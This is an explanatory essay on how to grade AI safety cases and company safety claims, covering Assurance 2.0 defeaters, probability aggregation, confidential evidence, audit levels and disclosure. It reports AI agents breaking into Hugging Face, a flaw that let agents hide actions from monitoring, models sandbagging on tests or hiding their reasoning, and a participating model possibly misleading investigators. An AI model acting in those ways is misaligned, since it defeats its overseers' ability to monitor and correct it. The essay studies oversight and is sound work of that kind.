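Lee and colleagues list three types of claim (assertions, claims that hold under stated constraints, and claims about capabilities), five types of argument and seven families of evidence. They expect the categories to overlap. The labels used earlier for splitting a claim fit the families of evidence roughly as follows:

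| Family of evidence | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Test scores | Observation |
| Operational or field data | Logs of real use | Observation |
| Comparative | The model makes fewer errors than the system it replaces | Two observations, plus the inference that they are comparable |
| Expert-driven | A panel rates the danger as low | Observation that they said so, inference that they are right |
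| Mechanistic | A signal inside the model that seems to mean "this is a test" | Observation of the signal, inference about its meaning |
| Model-based | A simulated attack | Inference, which assumes that the simulation is realistic |
| Formal methods | A mathematical proof | Inference, certain if its assumptions hold |

Most claims in a safety case are inferences. The top claim is written in the present tense but is a forecast, because the harm it rules out would happen after release. The word "unacceptable" also adds a value judgement, which needs what Lee and colleagues call a normative argument.

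Assumptions have no family of their own. They are part of the arguments, where writers can easily leave them out. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows how to avoid this. Debate is a training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The sketch concerns a slightly superhuman system that does AI research inside a company. It states that its argument relies on the setting being low-stakes, which in turn assumes good enough security, and it names other assumptions too. A reader who doubts the security knows which step to question. By contrast, Anthropic's sentence about Mythos 5.1 and scarce talent did not state its premise about what holds weapon-makers back.

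### An argument that a model cannot help hackers

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much confidence an argument made of many parts deserves. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to a safety case about hacking. That safety case is an inability argument, or an argument that the system is safe because it cannot cause the harm. Developers of more capable systems need a control argument (safeguards would stop the harm) or a trustworthiness argument (the system could cause the harm but won't).

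The case follows a template by Goemans and colleagues, which divides the top claim in two. The first part is that the model would not help attackers with conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and the second is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release.

Barrett and colleagues invented details to fill in that half. In their version, the company can detect a new kind of attack and take the AI offline within seven days, because:

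- monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day
- staff update the safety case within five days of detection
- the company takes the system offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false.

The times of one, five and one give a total of seven only if each activity starts as soon as the last one ends. Assurance 2.0 requires the writers to state that condition as a side-claim. Each of the three smaller claims also needs a side-claim that connects it to its evidence. For the shutdown, the evidence is a successful drill and the side-claim is that the drill resembles a real emergency. This fragment of the argument therefore has seven parts: three links from evidence to a claim, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim about delays.

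Assurance 2.0 has three stages. The writers first build the positive case, in which each step must either follow logically or pass a credibility threshold. They then search for defeaters, which are reasons that would break a step if they were true. Finally, they record the remaining doubts and decide whether the company can accept them.

### Looking for defeaters

The shutdown drill can illustrate the three main types of defeater:

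- **Rebutting:** there is evidence that the claim is false. In a real emergency last year, the shutdown took three days.
- **Undermining:** the evidence itself is poor. Nobody timed the drill properly.
- **Undercutting:** the evidence is sound but does not support the claim. Executives who follow the protocol in a drill may hesitate when a shutdown would cost the company money.

Assurance 2.0 treats a claim with an unresolved defeater as unsupported, along with every claim above it. However, the team can decide that a defeater is only a minor "residual doubt" and accept the risk. Barrett and colleagues found no method in Assurance 2.0 for assessing that risk. For new kinds of attack, they doubt that anyone could assess it convincingly, since the hazard is unknown by definition.

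The people who write a safety case usually want the system released, so confirmation bias is a risk. They might test the model on a task that is harder than real hacking and be reassured when it fails. Barrett and colleagues recommend that team members attack the argument first, followed by colleagues from elsewhere in the organisation and then outsiders. They cite an outside review that uncovered a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. They compare the process to a trial, in which the biases of prosecution and defence largely cancel out. That comparison is somewhat generous, because a prosecutor can demand evidence, while outside reviewers of an AI company usually see only what the company chooses to show them.

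### Fifty experts played by one model

Raters put a number on the whole case by first estimating how probable each of the lowest-level claims is, given its evidence. A claim can be rated highly probable even when its evidence is weak, because the rater may already have thought it likely. A test result that raises a rater's estimate from 90% to 92% contributes almost nothing, while one that raises it from 30% to 92% contributes a great deal. In Assurance 2.0, raters therefore also measure the change, either as a difference (2 points against 62) or as the logarithm of the ratio (0.02 against 1.12). Bloomfield and Rushby set no threshold for how large the change should be.

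Some of these probabilities are forecasts, such as the probability that executives would shut a system down. Forecasters often use the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each playing one of 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel went through up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure gave more weight to panellists whose estimates changed least between rounds, which penalises a panellist that changes its estimate for a good reason.

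The panel's first test used 100 settled questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters, meaning that events it rated at 70% came closer to happening 70% of the time. It also gave less extreme answers. Good calibration does not show that a panel can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40% of the events happened, a panel that answered "40%" to every question would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone predict which events would happen.

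The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters from the template was to be right. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%. The other defeater, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning (extra training that testers use to bring out hidden abilities), got 19%. Across ten repeats of the whole exercise, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points.

Barrett and colleagues see this consistency as a strength of the method, and it does make the figures reproducible. But all fifty panellists are the same model, so they share its blind spots, and repeating the exercise will not expose them. Several of the defeaters are also too vague to have a probability. "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" got 71%, but the word "may" makes it hard to think of a finding that would prove it false. Splitting the claim properly would have exposed this vagueness before anybody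 asked for a probability.

The estimates may still help a team decide which defeaters to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues would consider how likely a defeater is to be right, how much effort it would take to check, how far it would lower confidence in the top claim and whether it would break the argument's logic. In the following example, the probabilities are the panel's and the times are invented. A team can check in 2 days whether developers have an incentive to avoid shutdowns (67%), but needs 40 days to check whether attackers' own datasets undermine the tests (73%). If the team stops once a defeater proves right, it will work for about 15 days on average if it starts with the quick check and about 41 if it starts with the slow one.

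If a system is already in use, finding a serious defeater early lets the company take the system offline sooner. But the hardest questions tend to come last, close to the release date, when the team has the strongest incentive to call them minor.

### Adding up small doubts

Some writers on AI safety have wanted a single number for the whole argument. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes an optional step in which developers give every claim a probability and combine these probabilities into an estimate of overall risk. Anthropic would ideally like to bound the probability of catastrophe.

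Suppose a conclusion needs five premises, each 95% likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Assurance 2.0 calls this the product method. If nobody knows how the premises depend on each other, the chance that all five are true can be anything from 75% to 95%. It is 75% if no two premises fail together, because the five 5% chances of failure then add up to 25%, and 95% if all five fail in exactly the same circumstances, because the total chance of failure is then only 5%.

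Assurance 2.0's other method, the sum of doubts, gives the 75%. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that it also assumes independence. The chance that at least one premise fails can never exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing, however the premises are related, so subtracting that sum from 100% gives a lower limit on the chance that they all hold.

For the seven-day shutdown, Barrett and colleagues assumed probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three smaller claims given their evidence. The product of these is 43%. Including the four side-claims, which are the assumptions that connect the parts, cut the product by more than half, to 20%. This implies that the side-claims averaged roughly 80% each. A safety case that left them unstated would have reported 43%. The sum-of-doubts calculation gave a result below zero, which they round up to zero.

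For this fragment to reach 95%, each of its seven parts would need about 99.3%. A full safety case is much larger. If it had 50 necessary parts, each would need 99.9%, and nobody can estimate with that much precision the chance that executives will follow an emergency protocol.

All these figures measure how likely the argument is to hold, not how likely the system is to be safe. If detection takes two days and the update takes three, a premise has failed but the company can still meet the seven-day limit. In the example with five premises, the argument fails 23% of the time. If the conclusion would still be true in half of those cases, its probability is about 89%. It is therefore a mistake to read "77% confidence" as "a 23% chance of disaster", though a developer needs some evidence from outside the argument to claim the extra 12 points.

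### Parts that fail together

Dependence has opposite effects on necessary premises and backups. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same team and budget might be behind the monitoring, the update and the shutdown. All three would then probably work or fail together, depending on how good the team is. Since the argument needs all three, the product method is likely to underestimate the chance that it holds.

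The same kind of dependence makes things worse when arguments serve as backups for each other. Suppose there are two arguments that a model is safe, each with a 10% chance of failing, and that one sound argument is enough. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. If they share a flaw, that chance can rise as high as 10%, at which point the second argument adds nothing. Even a 2% chance of a flaw that breaks both raises it to about 2.7%, if the arguments are otherwise independent.

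Two tests of hacking ability could easily share a flaw. If a model recognises both a benchmark and an exercise with human experts as tests and holds back, it will do badly on both, so the two results may not be separate evidence that it lacks the ability. A third test of the same kind would not help much.

Assurance 2.0 has a formula for how much a second piece of evidence adds. For a claim C and pieces of evidence E₁ and E₂:

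P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

A second piece of evidence adds most when it is likely if the claim is true but people who have seen the first piece don't already expect it. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true after one test, and a second test would give a reassuring result 95% of the time if the claim is true. A reassuring result then raises the claim's probability to only about 53% if people already put the chance of that result at 90%, but to 95% if they put it at 50%.

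Testers can sometimes measure dependence instead of guessing at it. Suppose they send 1,000 harmful requests through two filters. Each filter misses 100, and 60 of those are requests that both miss. The combined failure rate is 6%, not the 1% they would get by multiplying the two 10% failure rates.

### Multiply, take the weakest link, or list the doubts

A grader can combine the parts of an argument in three main ways. For a conclusion that needs five premises at 95%, they work out like this:

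| Rule | Result | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the probabilities | 77% | Comparing two versions of an argument | The inputs are often guesses |
| Take the weakest necessary link | 95% | Combining grades in words | The number of doubtful steps makes no difference |
| List the unresolved defeaters | No number | Deciding what to fix | No cut-off for release |

Multiplying the confidence in each part of an argument makes people notice that many small doubts combine into a large one. The arithmetic is simple enough for an executive to check. Barrett and colleagues think trying to produce the numbers improves the safety case even when the numbers are poor.

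The main objection to multiplying is false precision. Barrett and colleagues explain confidence with a weather forecaster who is right 19 times in 20 and can therefore be 95% confident in a forecast. That figure comes from counting past forecasts. Nobody has a comparable record of which safety cases for advanced AI proved right, so "95% confidence" in one of them can't mean the same thing.

Specialists are also sceptical of numerical methods. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed these methods negatively and one positively. They also cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, which found that some of the methods gave implausible results and that proponents usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them. Bloomfield and Rushby think their own method escapes this criticism because it applies numbers only to arguments that have already passed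 a check of their logic. But they say its absolute values mean little and recommend it mainly for less critical systems, so it is not suited to the most serious claims about AI.

Multiplying also gives thorough writers a lower score. Each extra step that is at all doubtful lowers the result, so a vague argument with three steps can score higher than a careful one with thirty. Bloomfield and Rushby allow raters to correct for this with a manual adjustment, but a team under pressure to release could use it to reach whatever number it wanted.

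Grading an argument by its weakest premise suits grades such as High, Moderate and Low, which can't be multiplied. It also shows where better evidence would help. If the expert ratings behind Anthropic's claim about scarce talent deserve Moderate, but the premise about what holds weapon-makers back deserves Low, then the conclusion is Low at best, and more reliable ratings would not raise it. If the grades are read as probabilities, though, this method gives the highest possible probability that all the premises are true, which is correct only if the other premises hold whenever the weakest one does. Ten Moderate steps that could each fail separately are less reliable than one, but they get the same grade.

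A plain list of defeaters preserves the reasons for doubt, which a number would leave out, so the developer can see what to work on. But the result depends on who searches. A careless team that lists two doubts may make its system look safer than that of an honest team that searches for a month and lists twenty. Confirmation bias affects all three rules, since people also choose the probabilities and the grades, but a short list is especially easy to mistake for a good result. A list should therefore include who searched for defeaters and for how long.

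For most claims about AI safety, the weakest link and the list work best together. The weakest necessary premise sets the highest grade the conclusion can have, and the list shows the reason for it. If several premises share that lowest grade and could fail separately, the grader should lower the conclusion's grade by one more level. Multiplying the premises' probabilities is worth doing when they come from counts, as they do with the two filters. This combination is a rule of thumb, and its reliability is untested.

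### Safety cases at OpenAI

Barrett and colleagues wrote in early 2025, when an inability argument about hacking was still plausible for the models of the time. That argument is no longer plausible for the strongest models, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have both completed a simulated attack on a company network. Developers of such models now have to argue from control and trustworthiness, and those arguments have more parts.

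In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

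The guidelines can be read as a set of premises with instructions for keeping them true. The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, reports that developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, test the containment repeatedly, keep records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and set limits on how often a model may recognise tests before the run is blocked. The guidelines do not cover what happens to a model after training. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, is unsure whether they would be enough but thinks fully implementing them would be a very large improvement.

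According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. This applies the weakest-link rule to people. One serious doubt is enough to stop the run, and nobody has to turn that doubt into a probability. But the vetoes are not independent, because the reviewers work for the same company and probably read the same documents. An error in those documents could mislead all of them.

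One of OpenAI's premises had already failed before the guidelines appeared. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The guidelines say that automated graders should not see this reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* concerns training runs in which OpenAI's graders had accidentally seen the reasoning. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether this had made the models harder to monitor. OpenAI needed that analysis because the failed premise could no longer support its conclusion.

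In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI says that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent the harm or raise an alert. The layers help less if they fail together. The Straits Times, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Such a flaw would also bypass the automatic pause in the September guidelines, which pauses an affected run if nobody responds to a serious alert in time, because an unmonitored action raises no alert. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

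## Grading claims whose tests are confidential

When OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, outsiders had no list of the flaws and no test results for the patches. For many claims about AI systems, outsiders can't see some or all of the evidence, so a grader should begin by writing down what they can see.

| What outsiders have | What they can conclude | Highest grade from this alone |
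|---|---|---|
| A bare assertion | The company is willing to say this in public. | Very low |
| A summary of results | The company reports these results, which readers can compare with its other documents. | Low |
| A redacted report | The visible argument holds up or doesn't, and the gaps are in known places. | Moderate, if no gap covers a necessary step |
| A statement by a reviewer who read the full report | In the reviewer's opinion, the hidden parts do or don't support the claim. | Moderate |
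| A partial reproduction | The results that outsiders reproduced are real. | High, for those results |
| Continuous access | The claim has stayed true for as long as somebody has been watching. | High, while the access lasts |

The grades in the last column are an untested rule of thumb. Each is the highest grade that kind of disclosure can justify by itself, but other evidence can justify a higher one. One model can belong in several rows. For example, METR itself measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, but outsiders have only Anthropic's account of how it trained the model.

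### What a reviewer can find

Anthropic claimed in its February 2026 risk report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the claim depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low.

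Anthropic's summary said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Its system card disclosed that five of them had at first answered otherwise, and that Anthropic had then followed up with them. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five never gave a direct answer, and considered it a significant problem that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no". Someone who read only the summary could not have discovered this problem.

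METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating any risky science. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. The headline "Independent reviewer agrees with Anthropic" would therefore be accurate but misleading. A grader should record separately whether a reviewer accepts the claim and whether the reviewer thinks the company's evidence supports it.

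A reviewer can also judge whether the hidden text matters. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the unredacted report on whether Opus 4.6 might act in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR considered the scope of these redactions, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they were relevant to METR's disagreements with the report. It concluded that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic without significantly improving public understanding of the risk. METR (2025) had similarly found the redactions to an earlier pilot report justified on balance.

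The last criterion is the most useful to a grader. If the hidden passages had little influence on someone who read them, the public version is probably a fair guide to the whole argument. It won't always be a fair guide, though. The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report differed on whether the company's research had doubled in speed.

Private information does not always help the company. Anthropic published results from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performs worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. METR (2026) called the overall risk "very low but not negligible"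 and several supporting claims weak. For instance, METR was unsure about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

### The terms of a review

Anthropic could veto or redact METR's review of the research section. A veto can cause a kind of publication bias, because readers see only the reviews that the company allows. However, Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed a missing review if Anthropic had blocked publication.

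Companies had less control over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They could redact information about themselves but not veto the report. They could also withdraw silently before approving the use of their information, so readers can't know whether another company did. METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected some decisions. It contested redactions only when it had a fairly strong case, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but such reports are probably slightly too favorable to the companies.

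A reviewer can have extensive access without being independent. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic had its own model, Mythos 5, review a later risk report. The company gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. Few outside reviewers get that much access, but Anthropic, the company under review, made the model.

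### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scale for how much confidence an audit of an AI company can give. Alongside the paper, Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, launched AVERI, a nonprofit that calls for such audits. Several of his co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems, so they have a stake in such audits. The costs and dates below are the paper's estimates from January 2026, and it describes the costs as very uncertain.

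| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | When it would be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months, at least | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

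At **AAL-1**, auditors examine one system from the outside. They send it requests as a customer would, and can also compare several versions, read its reasoning and switch off its filters. They run their own tests for dangerous abilities, read a limited set of documents and interview a few key staff. These audits can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They miss abilities that appear only under sophisticated elicitation, and anything the company hides. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) compares this level to the outside evaluations that AI labs already use.

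At **AAL-2**, auditors also see some of the model's internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of past incidents and the company's safety case. They rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations, check that they are examining the model in use, and interview staff in several departments. They can catch sloppiness, cherry-picked results and differences between policy and practice in the areas they examine, but they will miss problems in other areas, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud. They might report that they reproduced the company's evaluations of its model's abilities and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

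At **AAL-3**, auditors have full access to every model and may examine any system or decision. They monitor continuously and review major decisions as the company makes them. They also account for the company's computing power, so a large training run cannot easily go unreported. Someone other than the company must pay them. They can detect most concealment, and could conclude that the company had run no undisclosed training above an agreed size. They could still miss tampered chips, collusion between several parties, or an attack on the monitoring itself.

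**AAL-4** borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, offer rewards to whistleblowers and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. They could tell whether a company had obeyed limits on training a model for dangerous abilities, even if it tried to cheat. They should miss only completely new methods of evasion and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues think such audits may be needed to check an agreement between the United States and China.

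A level describes how reliable the audit is, not whether the company is safe. An AAL-3 audit might establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards do not work. A company that advertised "AAL-2" without the auditor's findings would be telling customers only that it had been audited quite carefully.

Neither AAL-1 nor AAL-2 offers much protection against a company that lies. AAL-1 auditors mostly take the company's word, and AAL-2 auditors assume that the areas they sample are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. Suppose a company has run 40 evaluations and falsified two. If auditors rerun eight at random, they have a 36% chance of picking at least one falsified evaluation. They would have to rerun 27 to raise that chance to 90%. If the company can influence which evaluations the auditors choose, or has kept a model off the list, the chance may be zero.

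Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it remains valid and to expire automatically when a key condition no longer holds.

### Has any audit reached AAL-2?

No auditor seems to have published an assessment under the AAL-2 label, although the estimated date has passed. METR does not use the labels, but its recent work has some of the required features.

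METR's deepest access to raw evidence came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

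The investigation's terms were much narrower than an AAL-2 audit would require. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report.

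The investigators tested whether the data were complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI supplied a larger set. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the board where the agents had communicated and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The messages also came from OpenAI, so the check was not fully independent, but it is far better evidence than the company's assurance that nothing important was missing.

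The investigators could not read so much text in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They caught several of its errors, expect there are others, and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied both the evidence and the main tool for reading it.

The Frontier Risk Report covered whole companies, and METR had access to their most capable internal models, but the assessment window was only a month. METR later spent about eleven weeks on Anthropic, focusing on research speed. These engagements seem to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data.

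### Rating the source and the information separately

Intelligence analysts often have to judge reports they cannot check. Many use the Admiralty code, also called the NATO system, which gives each report a letter for its source and a number for its content.

| Source | | Information | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
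| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

F and 6 mean that the analyst doesn't know, so they are not the worst ratings. A new AI company with no record should get F, even though E is tempting.

One example is Anthropic's statement that none of the 16 survey participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Anthropic ran the survey and disclosed the five awkward first answers itself, but it had a stake in the result and outsiders can check few of its internal claims, so a source grade of C seems fair. A reader of the summary and the system card would probably have rated the statement C3, with a 3 because it was plausible but nobody outside Anthropic had confirmed it.

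After METR's review, the statement deserves C4. Nobody knows what the participant who never answered directly believed, so the record doesn't support "none". The corrected version, that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, deserves C2. It can't get a 1 because confirmation has to come from an independent source, and METR saw only Anthropic's summaries of those conversations. For the same reason, ten news articles that repeat a company's figure don't confirm it.

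The code works much better for reports of fact than for conclusions. The claim that the risk is very low is an inference from the survey and other evidence, so graders have to assess it as an argument.

Critics, including the psychologists Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, object that the terms are vague and that the system gives analysts little guidance on choosing between them. Studies of military personnel have also found that people let one rating influence the other, which produces mostly matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3 and defeats the purpose of having two ratings. A grader can reduce the problem by rating the information before looking up who supplied it, though this is hardly possible with a company's system card. Giving a company different letters for different kinds of statement also helps, because the company may be very reliable about a model's test score but less so about whether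 the score matters.

### Rating the document and the evidence separately

*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) separates the quality of a public document from confidence in the evidence behind it. A document can explain its reasoning clearly while all the data remain secret, and a company can test carefully but describe the tests badly.

The user rates a document from 0 to 4 in eight categories, including the harm it addresses, how the developer tested the model, and who could challenge the decision. The category weights add up to 100, and the largest, 18, is for safeguards and the risk that remains after them. To get the total, the user multiplies each weight by the rating divided by 4 and adds the results. The user separately labels confidence in the evidence as High, Medium or Low.

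Samadi has sensible rules for missing information. If a category falls outside the document's scope, it doesn't count towards the total. If the company has not reported something, the document gets little or no credit for it, even though the company may have done the work. Redacted material can earn partial credit when the company explains what it withheld and why, and leaves enough of the argument for readers to assess.

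The worked example is a passage in which OpenAI promises to publish information about its safety tests with major releases. Samadi gives it four 3s and four 2s, for a total of 61 out of 100, and labels confidence in the evidence Medium. That label looks too generous, because Samadi defines confidence as Low when a claim depends mainly on redacted, unspecified or "future-tense" evidence, and a promise to publish is clearly future-tense.

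This is one researcher's proposal, and nobody seems to have tested whether two people would give the same document similar scores. If they differed by one point on safeguards, their totals would differ by 4.5, so small differences between documents' scores mean little. Samadi calls the weights approximate and warns that companies could game the categories by mentioning all of them. The two-part rating is still worth copying because it helps keep a well-written system card from being mistaken for strong evidence.

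### When an index has to score missing information

Seven outside experts graded the safety practices of nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit, gathered public information and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+.

All five companies that answered the survey scored higher than the four that did not. The respondents averaged 1.83 out of a maximum of 4.3, and the others averaged 0.58, but Z.ai, the lowest respondent, scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, the highest non-respondent. Companies with better practices may be more willing to answer, or the answers may have earned them credit for practices that silent companies also have. Taking part in the survey was also one of the 37 indicators. xAI answered earlier surveys but not this one, and its grade fell from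 D to F. The experts also had substantive criticisms of xAI, so it is hard to know how much its silence contributed.

The institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, so a company can lose marks by saying nothing or gain them by exaggerating. The index leaves out practices that companies rarely disclose, such as spending on security to protect their models from theft. An overall grade is best read as a grade for documented safety practices, and an F for a company that discloses nothing is weak evidence about its actual practices.

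### Does silence count against a claim?

Some people treat a company's silence as evidence that it has something to hide. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why this can be reasonable. If sellers can easily prove that their products are good, those with the best products will do so. Buyers will then think less of the sellers who stay silent, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to offer proof too, and so on until only the worst are silent.

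Some argue that AI companies have good reasons for secrecy. A detailed test of weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon, a description of a company's monitoring could help attackers avoid it, and training methods are valuable to competitors. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details are legitimately confidential, and they use this as one of their main arguments for auditors.

Both sides can be right, because the inference depends on how much more likely a company is to withhold a bad result than a good one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a test went badly, and then the company doesn't publish the result.

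| The company's habit | Chance that the test went badly, given silence |
|---|---|
| It publishes 90% of good results and 20% of bad ones | 89% |
| It withholds 95% of good results and all bad ones | 51% |
| It withholds every result of this kind | 50% |

A company's silence about a test result is strong evidence against a claim when the company ran the test, could have published the result safely and easily, and usually publishes good results of that kind. If it reported scores for its previous three models but not for its newest, readers should suspect a bad score. Silence is almost no evidence against a claim when the company decided, before it knew the results, to withhold such results as a policy. If readers don't know whether the company ran the test, silence may just mean that it didn't.

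Secrecy doesn't support the claim in any of these cases. A company may have a good reason to withhold its bioweapons tests, and in that case readers shouldn't hold the silence against it, but they still haven't seen any evidence, so the grade for the public evidence stays low. I think much of the dispute comes from confusing "we can't conclude the claim is false" with "we should accept it as true".

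The reason for secrecy matters too. Publishing the details of a hazard could hurt the public, whereas trade secrecy mainly protects the company and can cover almost anything. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's intellectual-property redactions included part of the pseudonym that one agent had chosen for itself. OpenAI may have had a good reason, but readers cannot judge it.

A company with a legitimate reason for secrecy rarely needs to hide everything from everyone. Samadi suggests that a company withholding details should still publish the kind of test, whether the model crossed the threshold, who made the decision and why the details are secret. It could also show the full results to a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement, as companies already do with financial auditors. If it does neither, it has a much weaker excuse, and readers can reasonably hold its silence against it.

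### Pledges and laws

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could watch decisions as they happen, which is a feature of AAL-3. But a pledge is not yet evidence, so it should not raise the grade of any current claim. How much evidence the evaluators eventually provide will depend on who chooses and pays them, what they may examine, and whether they can publish without the company's permission.

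Governments can make outside checks compulsory, but the European Union's AI Act does so only in part. It requires a "conformity assessment" for high-risk uses, though for many of them, including deciding who gets a loan, the system's supplier may do the assessment itself. Fortune reports that some people still read the Act and its accompanying code as implying a need for independent auditors. In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 includes an audit duty, and the Future of Life Institute lists it among state laws that are in force or due to take effect. A legally required audit may still be shallow, so a grader would need to ask what access the auditors had. But a grader can infer more from a missing audit when the law requires one, because a company that misses the deadline has to explain why. Where audits are voluntary, the company may simply never have arranged one.

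## Grading claims that no available test can settle

Even an auditor with full access to a company can't settle some of the most serious claims about AI systems, because nobody has run the decisive test. The test is missing for one of four reasons.

Some tests would be too dangerous or unethical to run. No ethics board would let novices try to make a live pathogen with a chatbot's help, so researchers study harmless stand-ins. Waiting won't settle these claims, because the real test will never become acceptable.

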